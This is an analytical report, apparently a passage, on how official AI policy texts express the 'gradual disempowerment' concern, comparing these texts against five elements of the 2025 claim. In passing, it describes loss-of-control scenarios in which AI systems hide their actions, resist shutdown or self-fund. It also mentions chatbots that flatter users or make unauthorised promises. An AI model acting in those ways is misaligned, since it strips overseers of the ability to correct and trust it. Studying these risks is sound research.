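# How official AI policy documents express the concern about gradual disempowerment

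## What gradual disempowerment claims and which documents count as official

Gradual disempowerment is the collective, possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. It can happen without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, as an alternative to the two scenarios that dominate discussion of AI risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or new bioweapons, and an abrupt takeover by AI systems with their own goals. They published a conference version later that year, titled *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

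The idea has since reached general readers through coverage such as CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), but officials rarely use the phrase "gradual disempowerment". They write about loss of control, systemic risk, overreliance, human oversight, societal resilience and human agency. Whether these terms express the same concern depends on what that concern is. It also matters who wrote them and with what authority.

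### How people could lose influence without a takeover

The argument starts from the large systems that everyone takes part in, chiefly the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit and colleagues hold that these systems are "fairly aligned", meaning that they broadly reward and produce what people want. (Researchers more often use "alignment" for a single AI model that does what its designers intend.) Two kinds of human influence keep a society that way. Explicit influence is deliberate, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Implicit influence comes from institutions' need for people. A treasury needs earners to tax, an employer needs staff, a general needs soldiers who will follow orders and a broadcaster needs an audience that pays attention. All of them have therefore had some reason to care whether those people are alive, capable and more or less willing. Implicit influence is easy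 to miss because, in the paper's words, "we have never seen its absence".

The argument does not assume that institutions have treated people well. Governments have seized property, revoked rights and organised genocide. But even the worst governments depended on human work, which gave people some influence over their rulers, and systems that failed to support basic needs eventually collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could remove these limits on how badly institutions can treat people.

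Competition would remove it. Once a machine is cheaper or better at a job, such as bookkeeping, drafting legislation, writing songs or keeping someone company, anyone who insists on a human is at a disadvantage. A firm that keeps its staff loses orders to one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure on decision-makers at every level, and expect those who resist it to be replaced by those who give in. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, adds an intermediate stage in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents that work alone.

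As people are needed less, both kinds of influence weaken. Workers cannot strike effectively if nobody needs their labor, and consumers without wages cannot influence companies through what they buy. A second source of drift is that where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. For example, a company that earns money by holding attention has always had some reason to publish material that is bad for its audience, but human editors' scruples or limited hours have restrained it a little.

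Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice the drift and stop it. They answer that the systems depend on one another, so pressure on one spreads to the rest. Citizens might try to protect human earning power through the state or public attitudes, but companies that profit from replacing people have a reason to spend their growing wealth on shaping both policy and opinion, and each success makes them wealthier. If the drift continues in all three systems at once, people end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and in the extreme case unable to secure their own subsistence. The paper classes that as an existential catastrophe and adds that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. It argues from incentives and history and does not forecast dates. Some critiques, such as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), dispute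 the mechanism it describes.

### A state that lives on AI profits

Kulveit and colleagues argue, for example, that if states raise their revenue mainly from taxes on AI profits instead of their citizens' labour, they "will have little incentive to ensure citizens' representation".

Suppose a treasury raises 80 of every 100 units of revenue from wages and workers' spending, and the other 20 from profits. A policy that halves people's earnings then costs it 40 units. Whatever their principles, ministers have a fiscal reason to keep people healthy, educated and in work, and taxpayers can do real damage by refusing to cooperate. Now suppose AI firms take over most of the work, so that wages and workers' spending bring in only 10 units and profits bring in 90. Halving earnings now costs the treasury 5 units. A minister with a fixed sum to invest will probably raise more revenue by spending it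 on power stations than on schools, and a tax strike would do much less damage than before.

This state still holds elections. It may well have more money than before, and ministers may use it to pay every citizen a generous income, but they no longer face a penalty if they don't. AI could also give the state unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for citizens to organise and regain what they had lost. All of this happens in the example without any official breaking a law or any AI system disobeying an instruction.

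Oil states offer a partial precedent. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) restates the mechanism and compares it with "rentier states" such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments rely largely on oil income and so, it argues, have no incentive to look after their people. The paper also claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent oil money freely on subsidies and public jobs. The two monarchies illustrate a narrower point about representation, which is that rulers who do not depend on taxing their citizens can be generous to them without having to answer to them.

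The paper proposes a tax on tokens, the units in which AI firms meter the use of their models, and urges legislators to act before governments lose interest in their citizens. But a state that came to depend on a token tax would be in the position that Kulveit and colleagues describe, unless another rule tied the money to its citizens.

### Five elements of the claim

This report breaks the claim into five elements so that readers can check any official term against them. The paper by Kulveit and colleagues instead sets out its argument as six claims.

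1. The loser is a population, not a user. *Who's in Charge?* keeps the two apart by giving the individual's case its own name, "situational disempowerment", which covers people whose use of an assistant leaves them with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that are not authentically theirs. The 2025 scenario is, by comparison, "more permanent, structural, and pervasive". A population could lose its influence even if AI assistants served every one of its members well.

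2. The cause is the replacement of human participation, not misbehaving AI. Each system may do exactly what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues regard methods for aligning individual AI systems as insufficient. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar process of delegation. Each decision to hand a matter over to a more reliable machine can be reasonable, while the decisions together weaken the institutions through which people challenge and revise such arrangements.

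3. Institutions stop serving people because they no longer need them. This separates the claim from a forecast of unemployment. Mass job losses followed by generous public payments might leave nobody poorer, and the payments would still rest on the goodwill of whoever controlled them.

4. The economy, culture and the state reinforce one another's drift. A writer could cover lost jobs, manipulated opinion and unresponsive government in three separate chapters and still leave this out, because the danger lies in what a loss in one system does to people's ability to repair the others.

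5. The loss may be irreversible and catastrophic. Here *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* supplies a useful threshold: the existential concern arises when people permanently lose the means of revising the arrangements, and not whenever AI performs a task that people used to perform. Delegation that people can still take back falls short of it.

The third element is the main difference between gradual disempowerment and a very large labour-market shock with political side effects. Such a shock would be serious but familiar, and governments have at least some practice in responding to one.

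### Official documents by authority

In this report, an official document is a law, a statement agreed by governments, an agency's guidance or programme, or an expert report that governments commissioned. These documents carry very different weight.

Among official documents, laws have the most authority. The leading example is the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, and Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* singles out the EU for choosing binding rules instead. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, has already amended the Act once. A phrase in one of the Act's articles can create a duty, and a company can dispute its meaning in court, so drafters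 have good reason to avoid a concept that nobody knows how to test. The recitals, which are the numbered paragraphs before the articles, explain the law's purpose and guide its interpretation without creating duties of their own.

Governments also agree on non-binding joint statements. One came out of the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Another is the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, which 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, had adopted when Fortune (2026) reported on it. The number of endorsers later passed 90, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, which describes the contents as voluntary principles. Such statements are evidence of what governments were willing to endorse together, though wording that so many of them can accept tends to be broad.

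Agencies' guidance and research programmes come from inside a single government. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government organisation founded in 2023, studies the risks of advanced AI. Its staff had examined more than 30 of the most capable systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its researchers also publish a research agenda, which the institute describes as a "snapshot in time". Such an agenda commits an agency's own staff and money and is good evidence of what officials think is worth studying, but it does not oblige companies or ministers to do anything.

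Commissioned expert reports have the least authority of the four, but they offer the most room to discuss a slow and uncertain danger. That makes them important for a claim like gradual disempowerment.

### Three expert reports and whom they speak for

The *International AI Safety Report* began with a request by world leaders at the Bletchley summit for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. The first edition appeared in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. The UK Government commissioned the report and the AI Security Institute houses its secretariat, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report). The House of Lords Library credits the 2025 edition more broadly to the 30 countries that attended the summit.

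The 2026 volume had government support, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over its content. It opens with forewords by a British and an Indian minister, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The published list of nominators includes China, the EU and the UK, but not the United States. The panel gave "technical feedback only", and the volume makes no specific policy recommendations. Its disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair or of any government that supported the work.

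The writing group for the 2026 edition includes Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who wrote the 2025 paper with four others, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose own gradual scenario is the other main target of *Why do we need social singularity?*. Ignorance of the paper therefore cannot explain any difference between how it and the 2026 edition word the concern.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal origin. According to the United Nations' account of the panel, the General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, and the Secretary-General picked 40 candidates from more than 2,600 applicants. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay.

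States appointed the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, but the members serve in their personal capacities, and no UN office reviews or approves their findings. In the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), they describe their mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" and disclaim any official position, whether of a government or the UN. Their first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had left unclear how it understands and secures its independence. That is a fair question about possible influence on the members, but their findings are not government policy either way.

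Despite its name, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is not an agreement between governments. Casper and Mindermann (2026) wrote it with a third lead writer, Oskar Galeev, to report the outcome of a scientific meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026. The more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei, the EU's AI Office, and the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes, but all spoke as individuals. They agreed on a list of mostly technical research problems and state that the result is "not a policy document". The 2026 edition widened the research agenda somewhat by making societal resilience its fourth pillar.

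These bodies share some of their experts. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Casper and Mindermann also worked on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Casper in the writing group and Mindermann as scientific adviser to the Chair. If the same wording appears in documents from all three bodies, it may reflect the views of one circle of experts rather than three independent judgments.

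A phrase in any of these reports is evidence that experts whom governments had chosen or convened thought a point worth putting before ministers. It does not commit a government or show that any minister agreed. The United States endorsed the broad New Delhi Declaration the same month that it voted against appointing the UN's scientists.

### Three views of the official wording

One view is that officials and their advisers had already been making the claim under the name "loss of control", since the expert reports described a passive form of it in which society comes to rely on AI for important decisions. A second view is that official writers reduced the claim to familiar harms to individuals, such as losing a job or becoming unhealthily dependent on a chatbot. A third is that official writers were right to claim less than Kulveit and colleagues, because the evidence did not support more.

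## The view that "loss of control" already carried the claim

The case for the first view rests largely on dates. In October 2023, fifteen months before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper, British officials described a society that hands decisions to AI and then struggles to take them back. International expert reports kept this idea under the heading "loss of control", and in 2026 Casper and Mindermann cited the 2025 paper under that heading in the *Singapore Consensus*.

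### October 2023: handing over important decisions

The earliest text is the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, published a week before the Bletchley summit to inform the discussions there. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models.) It carries little formal weight, since the UK government (2023) introduced it with a notice that it "does not represent government policy". The government also named outside experts who had reviewed the paper, including Bengio and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

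The government paper lists two factors that could contribute to loss of control. The first is that "Humans increasingly hand over control of important decisions to AIs", and taking control back becomes harder. This could happen even if AI systems don't seek influence. The second is that AI systems might actively seek influence for themselves.

They then explained how this might happen. Organisations already use systems that cause unexpected harm, such as recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content. They still hand over more control because the systems are cheaper than people or work at least as well, and competition strengthens that incentive as AI improves. People also trust the systems too much. In a Deloitte survey that the officials cited, 43% of generative AI users wrongly believed that its answers were always factually correct. Once production depends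 on AI, restoring human control becomes expensive and perhaps dangerous, since the systems may have changed their surroundings in ways that nobody understands. AI may then "steer society in a direction that is at odds with its long-term interests", without any developer intending it. Many people might notice and still be unable to stop it, a situation the officials compared to climate change.

This is close to the 2025 argument because the two draw on overlapping sources. A footnote to the passage on steering society cites two essays, Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* and Andrew Critch's essay on "robust agent-agnostic processes". Kulveit and colleagues cite the same Christiano essay as a forerunner, along with a 2023 paper by Critch and Stuart Russell. Christiano expected machine learning to make society better at getting whatever it can measure, with a "slow-rolling catastrophe" as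 the possible result. Critch and Russell described companies that automate to work faster and then prefer to trade with other automated companies. Eventually these companies form a closed loop and no longer need people as workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect people.

The British officials left out that last step, which is the third of the five elements. They explained why a society would find it hard to withdraw from AI, but not why firms or ministries would stop needing people. They also wrote of handing control to "misaligned" systems, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect the drift even if every system follows its instructions. The 2023 text therefore contains the first element and much of the second. It also comes close to the fifth, reporting that many experts feared a permanent and catastrophic loss of control over advanced AI.

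The summit discussion was narrower. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), the roundtable on loss of control considered whether "very advanced AI" could escape human control and oversight. The summary's first point is that current systems are relatively easy to control, partly because they need human prompting. That is reassuring about machines that act on their own, but it has little bearing on the other factor, because a system that waits for a prompt can still end up making most of a ministry's decisions.

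### May 2024: delegation as a risk factor

Bengio chaired the interim edition of the expert report that the summit had commissioned, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). Its 75 contributors included Christiano, who served as a senior adviser until he joined the US AI Safety Institute. They defined loss of control as a situation in which "society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced general-purpose AI agents", even when the agents are clearly causing harm. (Agents are AI systems that can plan and act with little supervision.)

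Under this definition, society still loses control, but of particular agents. Handing over decisions, described in 2023 as one of two routes to loss of control, is now one of the conditions that make it more likely. The experts noted that economic pressure may favour automation despite its harms, and that people who rely too heavily on agents will find them harder to oversee. They added that automated decisions in government, the military and the courts might increase concern about AI's influence over society.

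Other parts of the 2025 argument appear elsewhere in the volume. The experts discussed society's possible loss of control of some AI agents under malfunctions, and labour markets under systemic risks. In the labour section, they considered a future in which AI does virtually all knowledge work more cheaply than people and wages collapse in many sectors, though they reported that most economists regarded such extremes as relatively fringe. In another section, they warned that a few AI companies could centralise decision-making to an unprecedented degree. They did not suggest that losing wages could weaken people's influence over the state, which is the kind of connection that the fourth element requires.

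### January 2025: passive and active loss of control

The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) appeared in the same month as the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, so it almost certainly did not borrow from the published version. The report gave the older idea a name by dividing loss of control into two kinds. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and then cannot or do not supervise those systems.

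Passive loss can happen in two ways. If a town council lets an AI system draft its budget, the drafts may be too complex, or arrive too quickly, for councillors to examine properly. Or councillors may be able to examine the drafts but stop doing so, because they trust the system and no rule requires them to check. The experts based the concern partly on research into automation bias, the tendency to accept automated outputs without enough scrutiny. They added that competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose.

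A diagram in the report sorts the scenarios by whether AI systems actively undermine control and, if so, whether somebody designed or instructed them to. The caption notes that the field has no standard terminology and mentions a related distinction between sudden "decisive" scenarios and gradual "accumulative" ones. Those terms come from a 2024 paper by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, which Kulveit and colleagues discuss as one of the forerunners of their own work.

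This is the best evidence for the first view. Passive loss of control doesn't require an AI to rebel, and it can spread through governments and companies under competitive pressure. When introducing loss of control in general, the experts also said that some experts think it might end in "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity", and marginalisation is close to disempowerment.

They gave passive loss only one paragraph. The rest of the section deals with active loss because, they said, researchers discuss it more often. It covers the capabilities an AI system would need to undermine control, why it might use them, and the disagreement over how likely that is. The experts agreed that the AI of January 2025 posed no meaningful risk of active loss. They made no comparable judgement about passive loss, which does not depend on the same capabilities and could in principle begin with much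 weaker systems.

The definition of control is a more serious difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report* defines it as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. The councillors in the example have lost that ability, but they still want the budget to serve the town, and a rule requiring them to read it might solve the problem. Under gradual disempowerment, the council's own reasons for its decisions would change. If residents no longer supplied its revenue or its staff, councillors could read every line of a budget that neglected residents and still approve it.

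The 2026 edition has a footnote on the passive form, but officials have also used "loss of control" for the active form alone. The House of Lords Library quotes an October 2025 speech in which Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, spoke of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

### The sentence in the 2026 Singapore Consensus

The clearest official use of the 2025 argument is in the *Singapore Consensus*, in a section on assessing loss-of-control risk. Casper and Mindermann include "passively ceding control" in their definition. Most of the section concerns active behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, and people who deliberately release highly autonomous agents. It mentions agents that already earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. Only the last paragraph adds that control could also be lost through gradual, systemic changes in which AI systems "accrue more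 economic, cultural, and governmental influence". It cites Kulveit and colleagues for this and uses the term "gradual disempowerment" in the next sentence.

Against the five elements, the result is mixed:

1. The loser is collective. Influence over the economy, culture and government belongs to a population, and the writers speak of human control over institutions, which goes beyond control over AI systems.
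2. The cause is only partly there. The sentence has AI systems gaining influence and does not mention people being replaced. The two often go together, but in a state that lives on AI profits the influence that citizens lose may pass to ministers or company owners.
3. The writers give no reason why institutions would stop serving people.
4. They name all three systems but do not say that a loss in one makes the others harder to repair.
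5. Irreversibility comes from the general definition, under which there is "no clear path to regaining control". The paragraph does not say how bad the outcome might be.

The sentence refers to the argument, but a minister would have to follow the citation to find the elements that the paragraph leaves out.

Little research follows from this view. Casper and Mindermann see value in understanding the dynamics and in "having informed conversations" about how to keep meaningful human control over institutions. Their summary for policymakers has an entry on loss of control, but none of its priorities concern a gradual loss of influence. The priorities concern AI systems and the companies that build them, and include tests that still work when a model can detect them, checks on AI systems that supervise other AI systems, and measures of how far companies have automated their own research.

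The 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues offered more measures that a funder could commission studies of. It proposed tracking AI's share of national income separately from that of labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the proportion of widely consumed culture made mainly by people. It also suggested using the complexity of legislation as a rough measure of whether citizens can still understand the law.

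The Singapore Consensus has a reasonable defence, because it puts AI policy research out of scope. It also calls elsewhere for studies of AI's effects on labour, inequality and market concentration, and describes research on societal impacts as greatly under-emphasised. Some of that work could help to measure gradual disempowerment. But the document does not connect it to loss of control, so a funder using the list to address loss of control would have no reason to fund it.

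### Losing control of a machine and losing control of a society

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, observe that Kulveit and colleagues do not explicitly frame their scenario as "AI loss of control", which raises a difficulty for the whole case. The 2025 paper does contain the phrase "a gradual loss of control of our own civilization", but this refers to people losing control of civilisation rather than AI. Kulveit and colleagues also contrast their problem with AI systems "breaking free from human control".

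According to Chin and colleagues, most writers use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer constrain an AI system. These writers often imply that people would then also lose the ability to shape the world as they wish, without making clear how. Either loss can occur without the other.

The 2024 interim report gives an example of losing control of only the machine. Computer viruses have long spread in ways that are nearly impossible to reverse, yet the internet has not collapsed. An AI agent that copied itself so widely that it could not be removed might likewise be a lasting nuisance without reducing the influence of workers, voters and consumers.

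The opposite case is a state funded by AI profits. Every AI system there may have a working off switch and obey its owner. The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as requiring AI systems to operate "outside of anyone's control", so this case doesn't qualify. Ministers and company owners still control the systems, but citizens have lost much of their influence over the ministers.

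A defender of the first view can answer that an off switch is worth little if it is too expensive to use. The British officials made much the same point in 2023, writing that economic dependence would raise the cost of restoring human control. This answer works when everyone in a society would like to turn back and competition prevents it, but not when the people in charge of the switches are content with the arrangement, as a government with ample revenue and little to fear from its citizens might well be.

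### Widening the term

The other reply is to give "loss of control" a broader meaning. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or "setting and getting" goals for short. One person, an organisation or humanity as a whole may set the goals, and they do not need direct control over AI to have control in this sense. They can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. Courts that cannot cope with a flood of AI-generated evidence, for example, have lost some control over their work.

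Control in this sense has four conditions, which can be illustrated with citizens who want their government to shorten hospital waiting times:

- They must be able to set the goal and revise it, which becomes harder if they cannot agree on what is happening.
- They need a working control loop, meaning that they can find out how long the waits are, decide what to do and then act, for instance by voting or striking.
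- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. (Chin and colleagues borrow the term "requisite variety" for this from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control.)
- The institutions that act for them must have goals that fit their own.

In the state funded by AI profits, strikes lose their power and the government's interests move away from those of its citizens. The second and fourth conditions therefore fail, even if every AI system works as its owner intended. This definition covers the 2025 scenario far better than the official ones do. It can also cover the third element, since Chin and colleagues treat elections as a way for people to keep a government's goals in line with their own.

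Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time, and their examples of AI frustrating people's goals include an airline chatbot that promised a discount against company policy. Because the term covers both this chatbot and the permanent disempowerment of humanity, a document needs further words to distinguish them. The definition also dates from 2026, so it is not evidence of what officials meant in 2023 or 2024, though it may be a good proposal for future documents.

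A wider term can blur the argument, as an earlier paper shows. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) listed "sudden" and "gradual" loss of control as separate catastrophic risks. For the gradual kind, Chin took a causal path from Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 paper, in which capable AI displaces workers until people can no longer afford to survive. But Chin defined the risk as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. This definition is closer to Kasirzadeh's scenario than to the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, which requires no such event. They also describe a milder "relative disempowerment" in which people remain prosperous while their influence shrinks.

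Chin chose the "flash crash" of May 2010 as a historical precedent, when automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American share values. The crash illustrates how a slow spread of automation can produce a sudden failure. It is a poor model of people permanently losing influence, because the losses were obvious and prices rebounded within half an hour.

More usefully, Chin and colleagues propose that any statement about control should specify who has it and at what level. The *Singapore Consensus* does not do this when it calls for "meaningful human control over institutions". A country directed entirely by a few hundred company owners and officials would fit that description, because they are human, even if most of its people had lost their influence.

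## The view that the claim was reduced to harms to individuals

The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* discussed passive loss of control in its own paragraph. The February 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers it in a footnote, which refers readers to a section on topics such as critical thinking and AI companions. On the second view, official writers typically treat the concern this way, starting with a society losing influence and ending with harms to individual users. Anyone can make the case for this view from the documents themselves, mostly from the 2026 edition.

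### The footnote and the section it points to

In the footnote, which belongs to an eight-page section on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues limit that section to active loss of control. They contrast this with passive scenarios, in which "the broad adoption of AI systems undermines human control" because people rely too heavily on AI for decisions or "other important societal functions". They say they "partly" discuss similar scenarios under risks to human autonomy.

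This wording is broader than that of the 2025 edition, which mentioned only important decisions, but the idea has moved out of the main text. "Other important societal functions" could cover almost anything that people now do for one another, from teaching to policing.

The rest of the section leaves out gradual disempowerment. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require AI systems that can undermine human control, tend to use this ability harmfully, and are deployed where they have the opportunity to do so. Obedient AI does not meet the second condition, even if a society comes to depend on it. The section covers competition as a reason companies might spend less on safeguards, but not as a reason they might need fewer people. It cites Critch and Russell's 2023 paper on automated companies only to support the statement that some researchers think human extinction is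 plausible.

The autonomy section, to which the footnote sends the reader, is about seven pages long and covers:

- critical thinking, which may weaken when people hand mental work to AI;
- automation bias;
- emotional dependence on chatbots;
- AI companions, which are chatbots designed to engage users emotionally and now have tens of millions of them;
- mental health, including both the risk of reinforcing delusions and the possible benefits of specialised chatbots;
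- the quality of the information people receive, which AI may lower through errors or by telling users what they want to hear.

Nearly all the evidence concerns people who use AI, such as doctors, writers and users of companion apps. The proposed remedies also target individuals or their workplaces. They include teaching people to use AI well, making them more accountable for their decisions, and running "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its employees depend on AI too much. Kulveit and colleagues instead propose measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting how much influence AI accumulates, strengthening human control over key social systems, and learning how to keep whole systems aligned with what people want.

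Bengio and colleagues define "collective autonomy" in their glossary as a group's capacity to form and act on shared beliefs, values and goals. They could have used the term to describe the collective problem, but it never appears in the autonomy section.

### What disappears between the two

The autonomy section includes some discussion of society. Bengio and colleagues mention that governments and other organisations have incentives to deploy AI quickly. Near the end, in four sentences on evidence gaps, they discuss what might follow if many people lost some of their autonomy, and call these possibilities "highly speculative". The table compares the footnote, the main discussion and those four sentences with the five elements of the original claim.

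| Element | Footnote | Main discussion of autonomy | Four sentences on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A population loses influence | Yes | No, the loser is an individual user | Yes, as the sum of many individual losses |
| 2. AI replaces human participation | Partly, since society relies on AI for important functions | Barely, since people mostly still do the task with AI's help | No, people still oversee AI but do it less well |
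| 3. Institutions no longer need people | No | No | No |
| 4. The economy, culture and the state reinforce one another's drift | No | No | Partly, since harms accumulate across connected systems |
| 5. The loss may be irreversible and catastrophic | Partly, through the general definition of loss of control | No | Partly, since harms may cross thresholds |

A reader who follows the footnote therefore loses the first element and most of the second and fifth, and recovers some of this only in the discussion of evidence gaps. This partly supports the charge of dilution. However, the third element was already missing from both the footnote and the British government's paper of October 2023, so official writers had not yet expressed it and cannot have diluted it here.

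### How the section uses the 2025 paper

Bengio and colleagues do cite Kulveit and colleagues in one of the four sentences, after stating that "degraded decision-making skills could impair humans' ability to oversee AI systems" in critical sectors. This might gradually make institutions less accountable.

The concern is reasonable, but it is not the main argument of the 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues. In a hospital that uses AI to read scans, the problem that Bengio and colleagues describe would be that radiologists keep their jobs but get out of practice and stop noticing the system's mistakes. Regular training without AI could help. Kulveit and colleagues describe a different problem, in which the hospital would no longer need most of its radiologists. Training would maintain their skills, but it would not restore their wages, their bargaining power or their ability to refuse an instruction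 that they think will harm patients.

The nearest passage in the 2025 paper describes what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". If people expect AI to take over a kind of work, companies have less reason to train anyone for it and students less reason to learn it. Human skills then decline, which makes automation more attractive. In the hospital example, a medical school might close its radiology course years before the hospital stopped hiring. In this account, skills can decline even among people who have never used an AI system, because nobody expects to need those skills.

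Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people could supervise AI that does most of the work in an economy, but their reason is that the AI would work too fast and on too large and complex a scale. A highly skilled supervisor would have the same difficulty.

The two documents differ in a similar way on AI companions. Bengio and colleagues ask whether companions make users lonelier or more dependent, and report mixed evidence. Kulveit and colleagues discuss companions as one way AI could replace people in culture. Companions can offer patience and affection that many people struggle to find elsewhere, and as more people use them, AI plays a larger part in shaping what people believe and value. Someone could be happier with an AI companion and still contribute to this change, so a survey of users' loneliness would not measure it. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how common and how deep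 these relationships become, as a measure of human influence over culture.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In the next of the four sentences, Bengio and colleagues consider whether many disruptions to individual autonomy could add up, citing Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025).

Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, such as a takeover by an AI system far more capable than people. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that interact, such as manipulation, security failures and damage to economic and political structures. Each makes society less able to cope with the next, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. For example, a country might have voters who no longer trust any source of news, courts that cannot keep up with fraud, and an electricity grid that attackers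 have repeatedly damaged. The country could then collapse in a financial crisis that it would once have survived.

Accumulative risk, like gradual disempowerment, is slow, spreads across several systems and requires no AI takeover. The main difference is that accumulative risk works through damage, whereas much of what governments measure could improve under gradual disempowerment. In a milder version of their scenario, Kulveit and colleagues imagine a state with less crime, less petty corruption, higher tax revenue and more efficient services, whose citizens have less and less say in how it is run. An official who watched for accumulating harms might see few and conclude that all was well.

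Bengio and colleagues also narrow Kasirzadeh's idea. They keep her connected systems and thresholds, but they describe only "individual-level disruptions to autonomy" as accumulating. The disruptions she describes include direct damage to institutions, which can occur without first affecting how individual users think. Earlier in the section, they cite her paper, which is about existential risk, for the milder point that AI-generated content makes information easier to reach but complicates its diversity and accuracy.

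Someone who knew the two papers only from these sentences would think both were mainly about what happens when enough individuals use AI badly. This doesn't show that the writers misunderstood either paper, since each paper had an author in their group.

### What summaries of the report kept

Many officials will read only a summary. The report's executive summary does not mention the passive form of loss of control. Its discussion of autonomy covers critical thinking, automation bias and companion apps, but leaves out the report's four sentences on society.

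Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources went further in a short web page titled *International AI safety report 2026*, last updated on 1 June 2026. The page does not mention human autonomy, and it gives one example for each of the report's three categories of risk: cyberattacks for malicious use, misleading information for malfunctions, and "labour market risks" for systemic risks.

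The page gives only one example per category, so the choice of example is weak evidence of what the Australian government thinks. The introduction to the list is more revealing, because the department presents all three categories there as part of the "increasing evidence that AI systems are creating real-world harms". A slow loss of influence that has yet to happen would not count as such evidence, however serious it might become. Even the labour example fits awkwardly. Bengio and colleagues report that studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, although other studies found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

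A much longer summary on Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, has a similar omission, which lack of space cannot explain. It discusses each risk separately, covering fading skills and automation bias under autonomy and AI companions under their own heading, but it does not mention passive loss of control or effects on society as a whole. The lawyers were writing for companies' legal and product teams, who have practical reasons to care more about harmful products than about the future of representative government. Still, they fairly summarised most of what the autonomy section contains, which suggests that much of the narrowing had happened before anyone summarised the report.

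A foreword to the report by the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw counts against this view. He lists the report's wider concerns as "labour markets, human autonomy and concentration of power". Concentration of power is a political concern, and no section of the report has it as its title. It is closer to the 2025 claim than anything on the Australian page, but the 2025 claim would hold even if nobody gained the influence that people lost. The British minister's foreword names no particular risk.

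### Whether the missing parts are elsewhere in the report

A defender of the 2026 edition can reply that the footnote says "partly" and that the autonomy section was never meant to make the whole claim. The edition treats labour markets as a separate systemic risk, and a later chapter discusses how to make society more resilient, so the parts of the argument may all be present in different places.

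This reply works well for the second element. In the labour section, Bengio and colleagues report that some economists expect wages and employment to fall significantly if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. As AI becomes cheaper, competition could increase the pressure to replace workers, and income could shift from workers to the owners of capital. They cite a 2024 paper by the economists Korinek and Suh that also inspired a diagram in the 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. The two documents therefore share an economic scenario, including the replacement of people that the autonomy section barely mentions.

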